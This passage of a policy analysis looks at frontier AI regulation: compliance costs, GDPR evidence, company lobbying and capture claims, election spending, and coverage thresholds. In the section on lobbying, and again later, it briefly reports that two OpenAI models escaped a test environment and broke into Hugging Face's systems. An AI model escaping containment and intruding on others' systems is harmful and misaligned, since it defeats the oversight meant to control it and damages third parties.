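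This supports the idea that, in frontier AI, exemptions protect the smallest firms and leave medium-sized ones with the heaviest burden. The study's percentages apply poorly there, however, because a developer may spend far more on computing than on wages. The study also leaves out the cost of learning a new rule and building relationships with regulators, which could be a large part of an entrant's costs.

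Some entrants may prefer rules on models to rules on their uses. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), advocates of rules on models argue that these place the burden on the few developers and leave the firms that use their models free to experiment. The Carnegie Endowment sees serious objections to this approach, but thinks that rules on uses can be just as onerous and often more so. A start-up that buys access to a tested model would pay for the test only through the price of access. If a developer with $500 million in revenue passed on the full $5 million cost of the test, its prices would rise by 1%.

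### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, took effect in May 2018 and applied similar duties to firms of very different sizes. Critics of AI regulation often cite studies of its effects, and some of the estimated effects are large.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, used by more than 27,000 popular websites. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), they report that the websites' use of suppliers fell by 15% within a week of the law taking effect. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly benefiting Google and Facebook. By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared in the market as a whole, and only advertising remained more concentrated, by 6.3%.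 Johnson and colleagues stress the short-run results because they had no clean comparison group for the later months, and regulators were barely enforcing the law at the time.

The pattern shows that a law can push customers towards large suppliers very quickly. It does not apply directly to frontier AI, because a website can drop a small supplier in an afternoon, whereas a frontier developer must raise several hundred million dollars before it has a product to sell.

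The effect on phone apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new entry fell by 47%. Many of those apps probably had few users, but the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as entry overall, which suggests that the law also prevented some successful products. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

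In their model, a developer launches an app if the revenue it expects is greater than the cost of development. The GDPR raised that cost and lowered expected revenue, so apps that had been barely worth launching no longer were. Spending $10,000 on compliance would double the cost of entry for an app that costs $10,000 to develop, but spending $5 million on testing would add only 1% for a frontier model that costs $500 million. An increase that small would deter only a developer already very close to giving up. The GDPR also restricted the data that many apps sold or used for advertising, whereas a safety test would reduce a developer's income only if the developer failed it or had to delay a release.

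Investment is the more worrying comparison, because new frontier developers depend on outside money. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used two databases of venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019 to compare European start-ups with American ones. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was 30.3% for firms up to three years old and about 31% for firms of any age that relied more on data. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that investors could not tell what regulators would accept as compliance.

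Part of the gap may reflect deals that moved rather than vanished. Jia, Jin and colleagues later found, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after the GDPR and shifted towards ventures closer to home. Each deal that moves from Europe to America lowers the European count and raises the American one, so the difference between them overstates the total loss. Even so, uncertainty is the part of this evidence most relevant to frontier AI. An investor can budget for a $5 million test with a published pass mark, but it is much harder to finance a company whose only product an official may hold back under unwritten criteria. An incumbent whose new model is held back can keep selling its older ones.

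The effects on profits were smaller. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries, comparing industries that sold a large share of their output to European consumers with those that sold less. Profits at the most exposed technology firms fell by 2.1%, and sales did not change. One-off expenses rose but operating expenses did not, and from 2019 the effect on profits was no longer statistically significant. An earlier version, a 2022 working paper, had reported an 8% fall in profits across all industries, but the published version found no significant average effect across its full sample.

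Frey and Presidente conclude that small companies bore most of the burden, though the result depends on how they measure size. Firms with few employees or assets did worse than larger ones, but firms with low sales did not. They acknowledge that their data contain too few small firms, and they do not insist that the GDPR caused the fall. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless treats the harm to small firms, and the concentration that favoured large ones, as the robust finding of this literature. That seems too confident, given how quickly most of the concentration disappeared.

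The same review describes a result that fits frontier AI better. Demirer and colleagues found in 2024 that firms cut data storage by 26% after the GDPR, yet their total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data made up a small share of them. Software firms' data costs rose by 24%, according to MIT Sloan. Evaluation is currently a small part of any frontier developer's budget, so even a steep rise in its cost would have little effect on the total.

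### How a test can help an unknown firm

A hospital can't easily check whether an AI model will resist an attack, so it is likely to buy from a developer it knows. This is already a barrier to entry, and a trusted test could lower it. Ben Lorica, a technology writer who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, suggests in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) that credible independent assessments could help companies compare models and insurers judge risk.

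An unknown developer could gain a lot from passing a trusted test. Suppose a hospital group would lose $10 million if an attacker broke through a model's safeguards, and it puts the chance of this at 5% for a famous developer's model and 30% for an unknown developer's. The expected losses are $500,000 and $3 million, so the unknown developer has to charge $2.5 million less to compete. If passing the test lowers the hospital's estimate for the unknown developer's model to 10%, the developer only has to charge $500,000 less. The test is then worth $2 million to the developer for each such customer, and a $5 million test pays for itself with the third. The famous developer gains less from passing because the hospital already trusted it.

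Some entrants would buy such a test without being compelled. But a famous developer has little reason to volunteer for a comparison it might lose, and a buyer learns less from an entrant's certificate when the leading product has none. Requiring incumbents to take the test solves this problem, even if it stays optional for entrants. Small developers would then benefit from a common standard without being forced to bear the cost, and shared testing tools could lower that cost.

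Whether mandatory testing helps a new developer depends on the test. If every model passes, a hospital choosing between models learns nothing from the results and buys from the best-known developer, as it would have without the test. If the tasks happen to suit the incumbents' models, a newcomer with a safe model may score badly and end up worse off than with no test.

Regulation can also strengthen the preference for large suppliers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that under the GDPR, websites may have kept the largest suppliers partly because they expected them to comply better, which would reduce the websites' own legal risk. A certificate would help smaller suppliers when buyers are unsure whether they comply, but not when buyers want a supplier that can afford to pay compensation. Insurance might cover that compensation, but Lorica doubts that insurers can price these risks yet because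 they have so little history to go on.

The current American scheme offers entrants little of this benefit. Because the capability threshold is classified, a hospital cannot tell what a developer's participation proves about its model.

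## What is known about AI companies' influence on the rules

Several frontier developers have asked governments to make safety testing compulsory. Critics see these requests as evidence of capture, while supporters see them as a sign that the danger is real. The requests are consistent with both views, so the record of what each company has opposed is more informative.

### What the developers asked for and what they resisted

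Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known request for regulation in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. His proposal would have required developers of those systems to pass a test.

The following year, California legislators considered a milder bill, S.B. 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. After Anthropic asked for changes, legislators replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers, according to the news report *California SB 1047 AI safety bill passed state assembly*.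 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Its successor, S.B. 53, relied mainly on disclosure. A California State Assembly analysis listed Anthropic among the supporters and two technology industry groups among the opponents. Three more business groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, argued that state AI bills like those in California and New York risked exceeding constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*.

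OpenAI was less direct. In August 2025 its head of global affairs wrote to Newsom without naming the bill. The letter, Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI was already working with CAISI and had announced that it would sign the code.

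The two routes would have had very different effects. A developer that followed the EU code would have done at least as much testing as S.B. 53 requires. An agreement with CAISI is voluntary and need not include publishing a safety framework, the California law's central requirement. OpenAI could therefore have met a binding duty with a voluntary arrangement it already had. But Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that large companies could meet more easily, which a company that wanted to burden start-ups would have had little reason to do.

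In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the same law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. A month before the request, two of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

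On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on a model's capabilities, with common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. Lehane also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before. He attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed two of the four bills on 8 September, so the formal endorsement came too late to affect whether those two became law.

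Stanciuc lists mandatory evaluation gates before deployment among OpenAI's demands. However, Lehane mentions such a gate only as a step that OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model. Lehane wanted governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, but did not propose letting officials block a release. OpenAI therefore asked for less in 2026 than Altman had in 2023, although Congress was much closer to acting on the 2026 request.

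OpenAI's support for Illinois's S.B. 315 is harder to dismiss, because that bill requires the outside audits that legislators had dropped in California and New York. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that the endorsement pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored S.B. 53 and has often criticised OpenAI. The article also gives a strategic reason for the endorsement. With federal legislation stalled, Lehane wanted to set national policy through similar state laws, a plan he calls "reverse federalism".

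### The accusation and the replies

The accusation of capture comes mostly from people who want fewer rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" based on fear-mongering, and blamed it for state rules that hurt start-ups. Start-up investors argue that regulation entrenches incumbents, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has raised the same concern. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article in The Patriot Post, makes the related accusation that AI companies want relief from antitrust law so they can form a cartel.

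Darren Kimura, who heads an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed changes to S.B. 53 could work as a "moat". Smaller developers would need more safety staff, monitoring technology and internal committees, all of which slow development. OpenAI had already strengthened its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, at what it called "great cost", so the changes would add little to its expenses.

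This argument depends on who the rivals are. S.B. 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, so the changes would mainly burden other large developers, such as Google. They would affect the small companies Kimura had in mind only if legislators later lowered the revenue threshold. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary even if they gave OpenAI an advantage.

Lehane replied that the rules should cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and leave out start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He also argued that developers now largely write their own safety rules, so public standards would reduce their power. Amodei answered Sacks in a statement that same month. He said that S.B. 53 spares companies below the revenue threshold, and that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers.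 The point about the threshold is correct. The point about customers is weaker, because some start-ups train competing models and are therefore Anthropic's rivals.

A newer version of the accusation concerns China. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Protecting that advantage is a plausible motive, but a testing law would help only if it reached those models. A law limited to the most capable models would miss a cheap model that trails the frontier, and a Chinese developer might ignore it anyway. Lehane himself argued in the 2025 letter that Chinese companies would gain from state rules because only their American competitors would obey them.

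A rule that barred American businesses from hosting or using untested open-weight models could remove a cheap competitor from the market without any Chinese company having to comply. Lehane's September post rejected that approach and said safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". The White House's voluntary framework also exempts open-weight models. To support the accusation, critics would need evidence that the developers privately asked for such a rule.

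### What researchers have found

Academic research on the industry's influence is recent and mostly describes methods of influence instead of measuring their effect. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 of 17) and advocacy (13) as channels of influence. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. They worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others, and less that it would create barriers to entry. The study relied on the experts' views in 2024, so it cannot establish how often these outcomes occurred.

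Birhane, Angius and colleagues compiled the largest catalogue of this influence in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, searched for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances. The most frequent were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", their term for violations and contentious readings of laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and labour. The arguments that most often accompanied these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it harms the national interest. Lehane made the national-interest argument in his 2025 letter, which compared AI regulation with burdens on the aerospace industry during the Space Race.

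The 249 instances cannot all be counted as cases of capture, because a company that breaks copyright law does not change a rule by doing so, and an argument in a newspaper may not change one either. The sample also depends on what journalists chose to report, and private conversations about the design of a test would rarely make the news. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or identify its causes, though they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency.

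According to Tran and colleagues' summary of Yew and Judge (2025), technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. OpenAI's proposal that a CAISI agreement should satisfy California law fits this description well. Sacks, by contrast, accused Anthropic of using safety language to promote rules rather than weaken them.

Tran and colleagues examined one formal channel of influence, the written comments that American agencies invite on proposed rules and policy questions. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. After removing short submissions, mass campaigns and unreadable files, they had 2,664 left. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against hand-labelled comments.

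Tran and colleagues found that, for comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming officials with technical material. A small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of all citations to a commenter's own work.

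Commenters who cite fewer sources may still be just as influential, because an official may give more weight to a developer's unsupported statement about its own model than to ten academic citations. The study did not measure which comments changed a decision. Even a comment that an agency mentions may have had no effect. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

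### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One of the networks, Leading the Future, wanted a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules. It raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from a project that tracks political spending. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million of this. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

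The Brockmans' donations count against the theory that OpenAI wants regulation to keep rivals out. OpenAI is the leading incumbent, yet its president and his wife gave nearly a third of the money for a campaign against strict rules. They gave it personally, a year before OpenAI's request to Congress, so the donations may not reflect the company's present policy. But they suggest that at least one of its leaders expected to do better under lighter rules.

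Public First, the opposing network, relied heavily on Anthropic for funding. In February 2026 the company announced a $20 million donation to an affiliated non-profit, Public First Action, which it said "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). By November the company's total had reached $40 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Amodei and five Anthropic researchers gave another $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, which also mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic's policies would benefit its business.

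Neither network fully discloses its donors. Public First Action told Axios in June that it had raised $80 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), but it does not have to name the donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this secrecy because the group campaigns for transparency from AI companies. Leading the Future's affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors either.

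The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly. Groups in favour of regulation spent $19 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). He lost to Micah Lasher, whom no AI company had spent heavily to elect, and who promised in his victory speech to take no cues from either side. Seeing the money spent against Bores may have made other legislators wary of sponsoring such laws, but nobody has measured that effect.

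By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, according to Gage. Of that, Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules, some of them funded by unions and technology workers, spent $44.4 million. Citation Needed puts spending by Leading the Future alone at $37.6 million, so the balance between the sides depends on the source.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage identifies, including a Senate race in South Carolina. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But Public First's own results suggest that party explains the outcomes better than AI money does. The Democrats it backed won, and nearly all the Republicans it backed lost. In one Florida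 district where the two networks supported opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

Supporters of regulation have also been cautious about AI's effect on the elections. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, consider it unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same of corruption and the cost of living. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but thinks the Democratic victory has made strong AI legislation much more likely.

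### Which kind of capture the evidence supports

There is much better evidence of efforts to weaken rules than of efforts to keep out rivals. It includes changes between drafts. Legislators softened S.B. 1047 after industry objections, and they removed mandatory outside testing from New York's law after fierce opposition. In Europe, Birhane and colleagues describe a Code of Practice, drafted with industry participation, that lost protections at each stage until those for human rights became optional. OpenAI, in its 2025 letter, and Leading the Future, in its campaign, also pushed for weaker rules.

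The argument that AI companies want rules that keep out competitors rests mainly on motive. The companies would gain from rules that only they could afford to follow, and some have asked for rules. But OpenAI asked for exemptions for small developers, and Anthropic defended the one in S.B. 53. No public document shows a frontier developer fighting to remove such an exemption. The rules could still create a subtler barrier, for example through the content of a test or the classified federal threshold.

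Companies tried to weaken the rules, and in some cases the rules then changed as they wished, but this does not prove capture either. Start-ups, academics and members of Congress also opposed S.B. 1047, so the companies' pressure may not have caused the changes. Nor is it clear that the changes harmed the public. Replacing criminal penalties with civil ones may have been a sensible correction, and it won the support of a developer that had reservations about the earlier version.

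Motive is even harder to establish. Before OpenAI changed its position in 2026, its models had broken into another company's systems, their capabilities had jumped, and its hopes for a federal law that suited the industry had faded. OpenAI would have made the same public statements whether it was truly alarmed, trying to limit the damage, or trying to shape rules that looked increasingly likely. How it responds to the Senate's draft bill, which would let the government block unsafe models, could help to distinguish these motives. A company that mainly fears the danger should accept that power even if its own next model might be blocked, while one that mainly wants a manageable law would probably support the bill in public but seek amendments that remove the power or make it very hard to use.

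## Which developers should be covered and how duties can be scaled

Whether a testing law covers a start-up depends mostly on a few numbers in the law's definitions, so companies have a reason to lobby over them. A company that cannot defeat a law may still be able to change those numbers so that the law exempts its own models or covers a rival's.

### Four ways to draw the line

Most laws on frontier AI start with a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training computation. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so they know before they start whether the law will apply, whereas nobody can be certain what a model can do until it exists. A high threshold also leaves out small companies, universities and hobbyists, who cannot afford that much computation. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) support such thresholds but warn that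 computation is an imprecise measure of how harmful a model may be. They would use the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

The computation used to develop a model is hard to count because a developer may train a small model on the answers of a larger one, generate training data with another model, or abandon several training runs before the one it keeps. Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that there is no standard method for deciding which activities count. The only earlier public guidelines they knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large technology companies. If a government adopted the industry's method, the companies would in effect set part of the threshold, because leaving an activity out of the count is the same as raising the threshold.

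A revenue threshold tracks a company's ability to pay for compliance. Andreessen Horowitz's article *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that small teams now build costly models, so a threshold based on computation or training cost will not separate small developers from large ones. The firm would gain from exempting the start-ups it invests in, but it is right that a costly model doesn't imply high revenue. However, revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and nothing on sale may have the most capable model in the country. A threshold based on spending would cover that laboratory, but one based on revenue would not, because it has none.

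A capability line applies to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), a submission by a Washington technology think tank, argued for this approach because some models trained with less computation could pose far greater risks than larger ones. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test, and whoever writes that screening test also controls which developers the law covers. The voluntary federal scheme in the United States uses a classified capability line.

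The last method is designation, where an official names a particular model or developer. It can cover cases that formulas miss, but a company can lobby for a rival to be designated, and a government can use designation as a punishment. American officials did something similar in June 2026 when they restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without published criteria. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that they later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Designation is safer if the official must publish criteria, give written reasons and allow appeals.

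Legislators can combine these methods. The Institute for Law & AI advised California's working group on frontier models that compute thresholds are an excellent first filter and that capability evaluations are a promising complement. Suppose 40 models a year cross a low compute threshold, a screening test costs $100,000 and a full evaluation costs $5 million. Fully evaluating every model would cost $200 million. If screening found dangerous abilities in five models, screening all 40 and fully evaluating those five would cost $29 million. The saving is worthwhile only if the screening test rarely misses a dangerous model, so the test has to be hard to game.

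### The thresholds in current laws and bills

The table shows the position in December 2026. Britain has no statute on frontier models and therefore no legal line.

| Law or bill | Training computation | Size test for heavier duties | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP for basic duties, 10^25 for safety duties | None | European Commission |
| California S.B. 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Legislature |
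| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | As in California | Legislature |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Above 10^26 | As in California | Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, H.R. 9925) | Above 10^26 | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. Very large: revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Commerce Department, upwards only |

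The EU AI Act sets two compute thresholds, according to CSIS. Above 10^23 FLOP, a developer has to keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. The safety duties, including evaluation, begin at 10^25 FLOP. The European AI Office can also designate a model below the upper threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model does not. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with a model above the upper threshold has the same core duties as Google. Recital 109 calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply, but a recital only guides interpretation.

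The American states give small developers much more relief. Their laws use nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Under each law, a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to publish a short report on each new model and report serious safety incidents. A large frontier developer, with revenue above that threshold, also has to publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments.

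Illinois adds an annual outside audit for large developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the first chamber delays both the framework and the audits until January 2028.

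The FRONTIER Act would place developers in three tiers, each adding to the duties of the tier below. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Large developers would also publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside auditor every year. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier.

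Unlike the states' size tests, those in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) add up revenue over three years, so a developer meets the $50 million test with an average of about $17 million a year. Whether a developer is covered therefore depends mainly on the spending test. In California, a start-up that has trained a frontier model, earns $20 million a year and spends $500 million a year on AI development avoids most of the duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a large developer, with three-year revenue of $60 million and spending of $1.5 billion.

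An established software company might earn $600 million a year and spend $300 million a year on AI development, including a frontier model. California would treat it as large, but its three-year spending of $900 million would put it in the lowest federal tier. Its duties would shrink if the bill passed, because the bill would override the three state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

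The federal approach matches duties to danger more closely, since a developer that spends $1.5 billion in three years can probably build a very capable model whatever it earns. It also protects entrants less than the states do, but that is easier to justify for a company that can spend half a billion dollars a year than for a small one. The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal is harsher on entrants. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory programme in which every developer above a compute threshold would have to submit its models for government testing before selling them.

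Nobody outside the industry can say exactly which companies these thresholds cover. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's list in May 2026 had only three models above 10^26 FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Brookings estimates that the California law covers five to eight companies, several more than the two with listed models above 10^26. Many developers do not publish their training computation, so public lists rely on estimates and are likely to miss models. A developer that says nothing about a model just over a threshold may therefore go unnoticed for some time.

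### How a fixed line drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose the amount needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies this rate to a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Years from now | Computation needed | Reaches the American line of 10^26? | Reaches the EU line of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
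| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes, barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

A year from now, a developer could match today's frontier models without coming under any of the American laws. The EU's upper threshold would keep covering models that capable for just over two years.

Threefold a year is a reasonable but uncertain central estimate. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months (a 2.8-fold reduction each year), with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At those extremes, the computation needed for the capability in the table would fall below the EU threshold after 1.4 or 3.9 years. The estimate is based on how well models up to 2023 predict text, so the rate for a particular dangerous ability in 2026, such as hacking, could be quite different.

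A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time, because leading developers keep using more computation. A legal commentary on JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of California's vetoed S.B. 1047 feared that a threshold nobody could update would come to cover routine development while missing smaller models with concerning abilities. Adding a revenue test reduces the first problem, since some of those 200 models may come from small developers. It makes the second worse, because an efficient model from a small company is then exempt on both compute and revenue.

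Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing S.B. 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it targeted. The law he signed a year later, *California SB 53* (2025), has the same limitation. The California Legislature acknowledged in it that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

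A fixed capability threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers smaller companies as training gets cheaper. If a $500 million training programme can reach a dangerous ability today, and efficiency gains alone cut the cost to a third each year, the same ability will cost about $19 million in three years. The threshold will then cover companies for which a $5 million evaluation is a heavy expense. But a model that can take over a hospital's network is no safer when a small developer builds it, so exempting small developers from the evaluation would protect competition but put patients at risk.

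The threshold could reasonably move if defences improved. Once hospitals have fixed the weaknesses that such a model exploits, another model with the same ability adds little danger. Growth in the number of companies with such models is a poor reason to move the threshold, because widespread access to a threat that lacks adequate defences makes the public less safe.

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants exceptional regulation to cover relatively few models. A relative threshold keeps small firms outside the rules as the frontier advances, but it could also exempt a dangerous capability merely because it had become common. A law may therefore need an absolute threshold for a few specific dangers, with a cheap standard test for small developers, and a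 relative threshold for the general duties that only large developers can easily bear.

Disclosure laws also have this problem. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument for leaving the choice of tests flexible. But a transparency law still has to specify which developers it covers, and the three states do so with a fixed number.

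### Cliffs and splits

A cliff effect occurs when a small step over a threshold brings a large increase in duties. The revenue cliff in the state laws is unlikely to slow a fast-growing developer, because the cost to it is modest and temporary. The compute cliff is much easier to avoid. If efficiency triples each year, a developer that had planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP can stop just short of 10^26 and make up the difference with about a month of progress. A developer planning to use 10^27 would need more than two years of progress, so the leading firms cannot stay under the threshold without falling behind.

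A developer can also train a model with less computation and let it spend longer on each answer. The definitions in California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act count the computation used in the original training run and later modifications, but not what the model uses to produce answers. Two models of similar ability can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Regulators can reduce these incentives by imposing light duties just above the threshold and adding heavier ones in steps. The FRONTIER Act does this and gives developers at least 90 days to comply after they first enter a higher tier.

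The period over which a law measures size also affects how soon a growing developer counts as large. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a developer's revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, it will not count as large until January 2028, by which time it may have released several models. The FRONTIER Act repeats the calculation every month, which shortens the delay.

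A company might also split itself into smaller firms, each below the threshold. The state and federal texts try to prevent this by adding together the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Illinois counts control exercised "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, describes an affiliate only as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another through an intermediary. Taken literally, this could leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a well-advised company would notice it even if legislators might not.

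Companies can also cooperate without common control. One could train a model and license it to an independent partner that earns most of the sales revenue. The developer might then stay under $500 million and avoid the heavier state duties, though the federal spending test would probably still cover it. Two independent companies could also share the training. If each used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, the result would be a frontier model under California's definition, which counts the computation of both. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computation to cross the threshold. Neither company would qualify, so the model would have no frontier developer under state law. Thomas would allow the government to designate entrants that are plainly structured to evade the rules, which would deal with arrangements like this one.

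### Who may move the line

Every threshold goes out of date, so in the long run the power to change it matters more to a company than the original number. An early version of S.B. 53 let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists both among changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

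The changes weakened the law but did little to protect the leading developers from competition. OpenAI and Google earn far more than $500 million and remained covered. The higher revenue threshold helped companies that earn between $100 million and $500 million, some of which compete with them. The loss of the power to adjust the definition is the more lasting change, because only a new statute can now extend the law to a developer outside it.

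California now reviews its definitions annually. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change them, but only the Legislature can make the changes. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can readily tell in advance whether they will meet the present compute threshold, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) counts the choice of covered companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

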